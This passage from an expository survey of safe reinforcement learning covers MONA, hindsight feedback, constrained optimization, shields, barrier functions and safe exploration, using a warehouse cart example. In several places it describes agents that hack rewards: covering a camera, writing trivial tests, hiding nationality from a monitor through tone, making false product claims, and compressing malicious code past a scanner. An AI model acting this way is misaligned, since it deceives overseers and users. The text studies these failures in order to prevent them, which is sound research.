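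The Alignment Research Center's 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes examining why the predictor expects a diamond on camera. Researchers would first collect situations without tampering and find an explanation, in terms of the network's calculations, for its prediction that the diamond will stay in view. In a new situation, they would check whether that explanation still applies. Normally the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the predicted image stays the same for a different reason. People could reject the plan because the explanation no longer applies, even if they don't understand the trick.

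At that stage the centre had no adequate definition of an explanation, and thought that finding explanations in a large network might be impossible. It suggested some small test problems, including one in which two cameras report colours, a pressure plate reports weight, and a robot can fool these sensors by pushing rocks of the right colour and weight into place. The centre expected ordinary training of a reporter to work in cases this simple. It wanted to test whether explanations would work too, since a method based on them might also work in harder cases.

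### Approving each step

ELK is an attempt to detect tampering. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a Google DeepMind method meant to stop training from rewarding tampering, whether or not anyone can detect it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent learns only from the score of its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

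In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the policy towards the action a that maximizes

r(sₜ, a) + 𝔼[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …]

where 𝔼 means the average over what might happen next. MONA replaces the later rewards with approval, A:

r(sₜ, a) + A(sₜ, a)

Approval is the score an overseer gives an action for its expected usefulness, before knowing its results. The discount factor is effectively zero, but the agent can still learn long plans because the overseer approves of steps that make sense as part of one. The training program cuts each run into single steps and treats each step as a complete run, so a reward at step ten never makes the action at step one more likely.

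MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved high return by combining two or more steps that would not be enough separately. For example, the cart gets no reward for driving up to a camera unless it then covers the lens. MONA does not prevent single-step hacking, such as a chatbot reply that flatters the user. An agent can also gain by making its current step look better to the overseer than it is, so the designer has to keep steps short enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

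MONA is stricter than process feedback in general. Outcome feedback scores a run by its result, while process feedback scores individual steps. Systems that use process feedback often add up the step scores over the whole run, so an early step can still gain from a later reward. In the two MONA experiments with language models, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent had the same scoring rules. The only difference was how many steps' scores the training program added together.

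### Three experiments

The first experiment was a programming task with two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. To leave room for improvement, they told the model in its prompts that it was a bad programmer.

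After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. In ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less training reward on average but did better on a separate set of reliable tests.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can still be correct. Lindner thought the scoring model had probably given broader tests slightly higher scores, although it was instructed to judge only correctness. The team had not tried scoring correctness alone. MONA therefore seems to need an overseer who rates the first step of a hack at least slightly lower than an honest step, even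 without knowing where it leads.

In the second experiment, the agent had to decide on loans without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave out the nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision 100 percent of the time, and cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it 70 percent of the time. The agent gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so it could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points using only cash flow.

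The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. The monitor's penalties for both stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed.

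In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it, so the monitor's penalty doesn't explain the hiding. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to Plan C. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes, for almost twice the reward. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that did the task properly, so the overseer was close to ideal. Even an agent that hacked every time at first learned to stop under MONA.

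They also added random noise to the approval and varied the number of steps over which the agent optimized. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task well, but it hacked again when it optimized over too many. Even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some intermediate number of steps.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced the near-ideal approval with learned approval. One small classifier estimated the probability that the agent would behave as intended, another estimated the probability that it would hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. The table compares Heath's best run with the original results, which Heath took from the data released with MONA and did not reproduce with full training runs.

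| Training | Runs with hacking | Runs as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, near-ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at the task in most runs may also be unable to hack. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize it.

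### When approval depends on results

An overseer could try to make approval more accurate by simulating what happens after each step. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can bring the hacking back. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The MONA agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because doing so led the frozen copy to make higher-scoring decisions.

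If a simulator is perfect and also simulates the agent's own later actions, approval based on its results gives the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. A less accurate simulator at least can't reward hacks that depend on something it leaves out. A prediction market, in which traders bet on how well an action will turn out, has a similar problem, because traders may notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and bet on a high score without the overseer ever learning why. Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on whether the overseer can see why a step is useful, rather than on what actually follows.

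This rules out the planner's world model as a source of approval, though it would be the most convenient one, because the model simulates outcomes. If the warehouse ran the model forward and approved of any step that led to an empty tray on camera, it would strongly approve of driving up to the lens.

A person's imagination can cause the same problem. Filan pointed out that approval fails when the overseer foresees a good-looking result but not the bad way it comes about. For example, an overseer might correctly expect a new company structure to bring in large profits without realizing they would come from something shady. An overseer who foresaw neither the profits nor their source would have no reason to approve, and one who foresaw both would object. Lindner agreed this could happen, especially with a prediction market, but thought it unlikely when a person imagines the steps one by one.

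### Feedback after a simulated result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that relying on foresight can itself cause reward hacking. They studied chatbots trained with RLHF, in which people usually rate a reply before anyone acts on it. The rater has to guess how useful the advice will be, and the chatbot's words influence the guess. If a shopper needs an 8K television, a chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely saying that one on offer has 8K resolution.

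In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rater sees a simulated result before judging the chatbot. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what the shopper finds out, such as whether the television really has 8K. This result depends on what the shopper bought, not on what the chatbot claimed about it. A false claim can still cause a bad purchase, but it no longer makes the purchase look good to the rater.

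In the main experiment, the chatbot could see eight features of each of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, played the shopper and the rater and simulated the results. The training used 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations, with no human ratings. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if the product lacked the feature the shopper needed. Otherwise, they divided the price of the cheapest suitable product by the price the shopper paid, so the best score was 1. Buying nothing scored 0. The table shows the results for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B.

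| Feedback in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of the shoppers bought something unsuitable, although nearly all of them were satisfied with the chatbot. Hindsight improved the advice even when a weaker model simulated the results.

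Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Before learning how their purchases had turned out, people rated the version trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight version 3.69. Afterwards, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 for the immediate-feedback version and 0.43 for the hindsight version. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 percent for the first and 23 percent for the second.

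### Where the two positions conflict

In discussing the hindsight method, Farquhar and colleagues regard misleading advice as single-step hacking, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They recommend dealing with it by other means, such as giving raters better tools for checking replies. To that extent the two groups are working on different failures, since Liang and colleagues address replies that distort the rater's prediction, while Farquhar and colleagues address early steps that make a later reward easier to get.

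The two groups disagree about what an overseer should see before giving a score. Liang and colleagues want the overseer to see the result, at least in simulation. Farquhar and colleagues want to keep results out of the score, and cite the loan experiment with the frozen copy as an example of how hindsight feedback fails.

The experiments support hindsight and foresight under different conditions. In the shopping task, the result was whether the television had 8K, which the chatbot couldn't change. In the loan task, the result was a score that favoured bias, so more accurate information about the score made the agent worse. Hindsight seems safer when the record of the result is reliable and raters are easy to mislead. If the agent can corrupt the record, or the record measures the wrong thing, foresight seems safer, as long as the overseer can judge single steps.

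Plan C takes four steps to reach the camera and a fifth to cover the lens. Suppose the packing desk is 12 steps from the start and each step towards the camera takes the cart one step further from the desk, so the desk is 16 steps from the camera. The software still gives a reward of 20 as soon as the tray looks empty, and each step subtracts 1. The overseer's approval is the return the cart could still get by delivering the parcel along the long aisle. At the start, a step along the aisle leaves 11 more steps, so it scores −1 + (20 − 11) = 8 under MONA.

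| Where the cart is | Next step | Return of the whole plan | MONA score of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Along the aisle, to deliver the parcel | 8 | 8 |
| Start | Towards the camera, to cover it | 15 | 6 |
| Beside the camera | Back towards the desk, to deliver the parcel | 4 | 4 |
| Beside the camera | Cover the lens | 19 | 19 |

Ordinary training favours going to the camera, because the return is 15 instead of 8. MONA favours the aisle even if the overseer suspects nothing, because the route to the camera is the wrong way to the desk. But a cart that starts beside the camera, perhaps at a charging point, can hack in a single step, and MONA doesn't stop it. To prevent this, the overseer would have to recognize the step as tampering and give it an approval below −15. Alternatively, the warehouse could drop the automatic reward and reward deliveries through approval alone, and covering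 the lens would then score −1.

Hindsight helps with Plan C only if the rater learns the result from something other than the blocked camera. A rater who sees the camera's record, or a perfect simulation of it, will believe that the parcel arrived, but a photograph of the packing desk will show that it didn't. The photograph would also expose a plan that misleads an overseer in advance, for example by describing the blocking step as cleaning the lens. But if the warehouse then trains the cart to get good photographs of the desk, leaving an empty box there may become the new hack. An honest reporter like the one ELK aims for would help with both methods, because the overseer could ask whether the parcel will be on the desk without relying on any picture.

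### What approval costs, and the case for outcomes

An agent trained with MONA is limited by what its overseer can recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it would learn the best possible policy if approval exactly matched the future return under that policy. If approval instead reflects the return that an expert would earn from each situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best next step by the expert's own estimates. But suppose the overseer thinks a quick, safe route through the loading bay is a dead end. The cart would get little approval for turning that way and probably wouldn't learn the route. With ordinary training, it could find the route by trial and error and keep using it.

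Their example of what might be lost is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Filan thinks the example overstates the loss, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and a top player of the time might have rated it highly. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate such a move before scoring it. Lindner also argued that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, just as people can recognize a great research proposal they would never have thought of. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

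The case for outcome rewards is strongest where the result is easy to check and is exactly what people want. A winning strategy in Go or chess is good even if nobody understands it, and so is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. In such tasks, an overseer's opinion of each step adds errors and limits what the agent can discover. Outcomes can also correct an overseer who is too trusting, as they did in the shopping task.

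Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to watch more closely for reward hacking and correct the reward when they found it. But they have reservations about using a monitor's warnings as part of the reward. Suppose an agent whose job is to make money starts emailing malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If developers penalize whatever the scanner catches and continue with ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, because it looks no more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think MONA may be worth using earlier, despite its drawbacks, in special cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

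## Constraints on what a plan may cost

Plan B, the shortcut, saves two steps without any tampering but causes a collision on one trip in ten. The warehouse has to decide whether the saving is worth the collisions. The 50-point collision penalty sets that trade-off by putting collisions and steps on one scale, but its effect depends on the rest of the reward. If a busy warehouse raises the penalty for each step from 1 point to 3, the long aisle returns 20 − 36 = −16 and the shortcut returns 20 − 30 − 5 = −15. The cart then takes the shortcut on every trip, although nobody has decided that collisions matter less.

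The alternative is to leave harm out of the reward and record it as a cost, a second number with its own limit. Separating the two can also make people's judgements clearer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on chatbots, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a rater who can state only one preference has to weigh the two privately. Raters in the study instead ranked answers separately for helpfulness and safety.

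### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c and a budget d to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary one. The aim is to find the policy π that does the following:

maximize 𝔼[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to 𝔼[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

J_r is the expected return on the left, and J_c is the expected cost on the right. Each kind of harm can have its own cost and budget. A discount factor γ below 1 would make later collisions use up less of the budget, but γ can stay at 1 for the cart.

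Suppose a barcode scan has replaced the camera check, leaving only Plan A (the long aisle), with a return of 8, and Plan B (the shortcut), with a return of 10. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the warehouse allows an average of 0.02 collisions per run. If the cart takes Plan B on a share p of its runs, its average return is 8 + 2p and its average cost is 0.1p. The cost reaches the limit at p = 0.2, so the best policy takes Plan B on one run in five, for an average return of 8.4.

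An ordinary decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but a constrained one may need a random policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026) lists this among the basic differences between the two. It matters because a fixed penalty may not determine how often to choose each plan. If each collision subtracts less than 20 points, the cart does best by always taking the shortcut, and if it subtracts more, by never taking it. At exactly 20, both plans and every mixture of them score the same.

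### Adjusting the penalty

The Lagrangian method lets the penalty find its own level. It combines return and cost into one quantity,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is the current penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy under the current penalty, then measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

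The penalty rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. With η = 50 and λ starting at 0, the cart takes the shortcut, which exceeds the budget by 0.08, so the penalty rises by 4 at each update and reaches 20 after five. If the cart takes the shortcut once more, the penalty rises to 24 and the long aisle becomes the better plan. The long aisle is under budget by 0.02, so the penalty falls by 1 at each update and returns to 20 after four. The cycle then repeats. The cart takes the shortcut once in every five updates, which is the right mixture.

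The multiplier of 20 is also the rate at which the return would rise per extra collision allowed at this budget. Allowing another 0.01 collisions per run would add 0.2 to the return. With the higher step charge, the multiplier would rise to 60 and the cart would still take the shortcut one time in five.

The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the policy keeps switching. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillation among the method's known problems, along with sensitivity to settings like η. Second, during the first five updates, the cart had five times as many collisions as the budget allows. The budget applies only to the final policy, so limiting harm during training requires other guarantees.

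### What an average allows

A budget of 0.02 allows one collision every 50 runs on average, so a warehouse with 1,000 deliveries a day could have 20 collisions a day and stay within it. Very different patterns of harm can also have the same average. Over 1,000 runs, a cart that gets stuck in a corner once and hits the shelves 20 times has the same average as one that collides once in each of 20 runs.

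Designers can choose stricter limits. A limit on probability requires that the total cost of a run exceeds some level k in at most a fraction δ of runs:

P(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) > k) ≤ δ

A limit on how many runs go wrong ignores how badly they go wrong. A limit on conditional value at risk accounts for severity by restricting the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5 percent. The strictest kind of constraint applies at every step and forbids any action that could lead to harm.

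| Limit for the cart | Trips by the shortcut | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.02 collisions per run on average | 20% | 8.4 |
| At most a 2 percent chance of any collision in a run | 20% | 8.4 |
| At most 0.02 collisions on average in the worst 5 percent of runs | 1% | 8.02 |
| No action that could cause a collision | None | 8 |

The first two limits give the same result only because the cart has at most one collision per run. Under either limit, two of the worst five runs in every hundred include a collision, so those five average 0.4 collisions per run. The third limit therefore reduces the use of the shortcut to one trip in a hundred.

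### Checking each step

Enforcing a limit at every step usually requires a mechanism that acts while the agent is running. One such mechanism is a shield, which checks each action the policy selects before it reaches the motors. If the rules allow the action, the shield lets it through. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe one, such as braking.

A shield has to keep a cart out of situations where a collision is unavoidable, because a rule that only forbids touching people would intervene too late. A cart moving at 2 metres per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop. If it can't swerve and a worker stops 1.5 metres ahead, every available action ends in a collision.

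Control engineers find those situations by reachability analysis. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative when something has gone wrong, such as the distance to the nearest person in the cart's path. The value of a state is the smallest margin on the rest of the run, under the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible:

V(s) = max over policies of [min over t of ℓ(sₜ)]

In the braking example the margin is still 1.5 metres, but the value is −0.5, so no policy can keep the cart safe. Such a policy exists exactly when the value is zero or more.

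Barrier functions deal with chance. As Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, a barrier gives every state a number that is low at the start, high in unsafe states and falls on average at each step. One standard version requires that

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- B(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state
- 𝔼[B(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ B(sₜ) at every step before danger

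It follows that

P(the agent ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ B(s₀)

To see why, suppose each run stops as soon as it reaches danger. Since B never rises on average, its average at the end is at most B(s₀). B is at least 1 at the end of the runs that reached danger and at least 0 at the end of the others, so the share that reached danger is at most B(s₀).

For the cart's one-in-five policy, B can be 0.02 at the dock, 0.1 at the entrance to the shortcut, 0 in the long aisle and 1 after a collision. From the dock, the next value of B averages 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. From the shortcut, it averages 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The conditions hold, and the bound of 2 percent is exact. A policy that always took the shortcut would raise B from 0.02 to 0.1 in one step, which would break the third condition.

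*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) says that barrier methods need a description of how the system moves, and shields need handwritten safety rules. Constrained training needs neither, so it applies more widely. Majumdar and colleagues try to remove the need for a description of the system by learning the barrier from experience, alongside the policy. Their algorithm replaces any action that would violate the barrier with a safe one. The guarantee is weakest at the start and improves as data accumulate.

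### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

These checks depend on knowing what leads to danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to limit risk when several theories fit the data. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is right. A majority vote fails if the member with the right theory is in the minority. Always following the most worried member is safe, but one far-fetched theory could then block every action. Their test follows the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

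Plausibility comes from Bayes' rule. A theory's probability after seeing the data is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability it gave to those data. Suppose the warehouse considers three theories about the shortcut equally likely and then records ten trips without a collision:

| Chance of a collision under the theory | Probability before | Chance of ten clean trips | Probability after |
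|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 100% | 72.6% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

The average prediction is a 3.1 percent chance of a collision, so a test that allowed up to 5 percent would accept the shortcut. The cautious test instead ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then rejects the plan if any remaining theory predicts too much harm. With α = 0.1, the test drops the third theory but keeps the second, which predicts a 10 percent chance of a collision, so it rejects the shortcut.

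Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true theory never drops out. As long as it stays in, the highest remaining prediction is never below the true risk. For 95 percent confidence in this example, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. Lowering α that far brings back the theory that predicts 30 percent. Even if the shortcut is perfectly safe, it would then pass the test only after about 40 clean trips. The cart can't make those trips until the shortcut passes, so the data would have to come from elsewhere, such as human drivers.

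The experiment used a simulated ten-lever slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. Each game lasted up to 25 turns. Over 10,000 games, a very small α led to few explosions but also little reward, because the test rejected almost every action. A large α allowed many explosions. With values in between, the test did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. A limit on each action can also allow a lot of harm in total. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93 percent.

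The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list, and a realistic list would be enormous. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a predictor of this kind as a guardrail for AI agents. The robot systems described below use learned estimates of danger that lack this guarantee.

### Results in simulated worlds

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave constrained methods a common test. Simulated robots move towards goals among hazards, and the software reports reward and cost separately. The first experiments allowed an average cost of 25 per run of 1,000 steps.

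Gorbov and colleagues call SafeDreamer the best method on its short tasks. SafeDreamer is a version of Dreamer that uses CEM to plan inside its world model under a limit on predicted cost, and its developers reported costs close to zero. For longer tasks, Gorbov and colleagues split the policy in two. One part picks safe subgoals a few steps away, and the other is trained in a world model to reach them. They report that this method stayed within the cost limit in every training run, on tasks that earlier methods mostly failed. However, training began with 30,000 random steps, which would be too dangerous for a real cart moving among workers.

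Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, avoid such steps by training only on recordings. They trained a world model on 600 recorded games of a car-racing simulation. A person then spent about five minutes driving inside the model, deliberately including unsafe moves, and about 66 minutes comparing 500 pairs of clips from these drives. If only one clip in a pair was safe, they trained the reward model with a target probability of 1 for preferring that clip. If both were safe and the person liked one better, the target for that one was 0.75.

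The agent entered no unsafe state during training, though the recordings included some unsafe driving. An ordinary reinforcement learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. When a second person repeated the labelling, the resulting car stayed off the grass completely. Its average return was 2,086, compared with about 2,800 for the ordinary learner, which had access to the game's true reward. This method puts safety back into a single reward, so changing the weight on one goal can affect another. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, giving less weight to car crashes also made the car hit more potholes, because crashes pushed it into them.

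### Language models

Safe RLHF applies the Lagrangian method to chatbots. For each answer, raters first check 14 categories of harm and label the answer safe or unsafe. They then compare answers in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model meant to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

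Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Because costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. An adjustable margin makes the limit stricter, but harmless answers can still offset harmful ones.

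Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) extends the method to models that also take images, and reports gains of 34.2 percent in safety and 34.3 percent in helpfulness.

Several successors change the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD, which restricts the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. Rectified Policy Optimization, which Wei lists among recent advances, penalizes violations on each prompt, so harmless answers elsewhere can't cancel them.

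Other methods change how training enforces the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty can work if it applies only to the excess over the budget. In the cart example, any such penalty above 20 gives the correct mixture, which is one shortcut in five trips.

Safety training can also damage a model's other abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* presents a method that removes the part of each safety update that would affect general tasks. The method needed only 40 percent of a public set of safety data, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or following instructions.

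### Robots

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one in simulated homes with a separate cost. They defined five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles the robot has seen but that are now out of view, fragile objects close together, objects that could easily fall, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation had a cost of 1. The table gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run.

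| Task | Trained on reward only | Cost subtracted from reward | Cost budget with a moving multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

In these three tasks, training with the budget produced 84 percent fewer violations than training on reward alone, and a slightly higher success rate. The moving multiplier also gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit. But eight violations per run would be unacceptable in a real home. The budget was set at 20 percent of the reward-only robot's violations, based on what seemed achievable rather than on how much harm a household would accept.

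Tayal and Nambi replace the average with an estimate of the reachability value. Where the estimate is above a small threshold, they train only for the task, and elsewhere only for getting back to safety. Their method is called ShieldVLA, but no shield runs on the finished robot. Over five simulated tasks, the average cost was 3.7, compared with 8.3 for SafeVLA, and success, meaning reaching the goal without any violation, rose from 37 to 50 percent. On one navigation task, the full method had 54 percent success, compared with 33 percent when the same estimate was used as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty.

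ShieldVLA was also less affected by changes in appearance. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours in that navigation task, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 7.8. Neither method guarantees safety, because both depend on learned networks. *VLSA* (2025) raises this objection to safety training in general and adds a layer of explicit constraints to an already trained robot model. *SafeDojo* (2026) still uses safety training, but does it inside a video world model that predicts collisions, so its safety also depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

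### Can the cost be wrong too?

The main objection to cost constraints is that a cost can be misspecified as easily as a reward. Suppose the cart's bump sensor misses half of all collisions. The shortcut then appears to cause a collision on 5 percent of trips, so the cart takes it on 40 percent of its runs and has 0.04 collisions per run, twice the budget. If the sensor misses every collision on the shortcut, the cart always takes it. If the warehouse goes back to the camera check, a collision budget doesn't stop the cart from blocking the camera, because that plan involves no collisions.

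The experiments support the objection. When Zhang and colleagues trained a robot with the same method in single rooms without the special hazards, it had 5.0 violations per run in the full test instead of 1.9. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers about clips that showed unsafe driving, and their method broke down once more than 15 percent were wrong.

One reply is that harm is easier to define than everything a designer wants. A designer can define a collision cost without deciding how much a fast delivery is worth. The racing study provides some evidence for this. Excluding skipped questions, its two raters disagreed on 2 percent of the pairs that included an unsafe clip (6 of 293) and on 23 percent of the pairs where both clips were safe (22 of 97). But the study had only two raters and one simple game, and the raters skipped many unclear clips. Whether a chatbot's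 answer is harmful is often much harder to agree on.

A designer can also make the cost err on the side of caution, for example by counting near misses as collisions, because underestimating the cost can hurt someone, while overestimating it loses some return. But a crude cost is not always cautious. Tayal and Nambi normally have a vision-language model rate each camera image for dangers such as nearby obstacles and lack of room to manoeuvre. When they replaced these ratings with a simple collision signal, the cost in the navigation task fell from 6.9 to 2.8, and success fell from 54 to 31 percent. In an object-fetching task, the same change raised the cost from 5.5 to 7.1.

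Bengio and colleagues' reply, the third, is to stay uncertain about what counts as harm. Two theories of harm, "a collision happened" and "the sensor recorded a collision", fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the sensor. Their test keeps both theories if α is small enough. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the test can reject a plan to block the sensor before anyone has seen one carried out. Someone must still have included tampering in the meaning of harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

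## Safe exploration: what it means and what can be guaranteed

With the moving penalty from the last section, the cart stayed within its collision budget once trained but exceeded it during training. Whether this counts as safe exploration depends on which of four common meanings of the term is intended.

| Meaning | What it requires of the cart | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy | The finished cart keeps to its collision limit | Any number of collisions during training |
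| Few violations in training | Total collisions during training stay below a set number | Some harm, which could include one very serious accident |
| No violations, with high probability | There is, say, a 95 percent chance that the limit holds throughout training | A 5 percent chance that it doesn't |
| Reversibility | The cart never enters a state from which it can't return | Bumping into someone and driving on |

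"No violations" can mean that no collisions occur or that the average cost stays within a limit. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) guarantees with high probability that every policy its method tries during training has an expected cost within the budget. Individual collisions can still happen under this guarantee.

### Being able to return

Many exploration methods favour states the agent has seldom visited. Their guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before exploring much. They wanted a definition of safety that leads an agent to behave like a novice learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter, who at first keeps it low enough to land safely if switched off.

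Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T. A policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home after a recall at time T) ≥ p

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its world works.

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety, which can be restated for the warehouse. A list of safe places is not enough, because the risk can depend on how often the agent visits them. If a loose floor panel traps the cart on 1 percent of crossings, one crossing is fairly safe, but 200 crossings have an 87 percent chance of trapping it.

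For exploration to be safe, a way back must exist and the cart must be able to identify it. If a room has two exits, one leading home and the other into a store that locks behind the cart, a cart that can't tell them apart has only a 50 percent chance of getting home.

Averaging over the possibilities also fails. Suppose a door either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. An averaged model treats it as a door that opens on half of all attempts, so in that model a cart that keeps trying always gets through eventually. In reality, the cart has a 50 percent chance of never getting through.

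Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much each explorer reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

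| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

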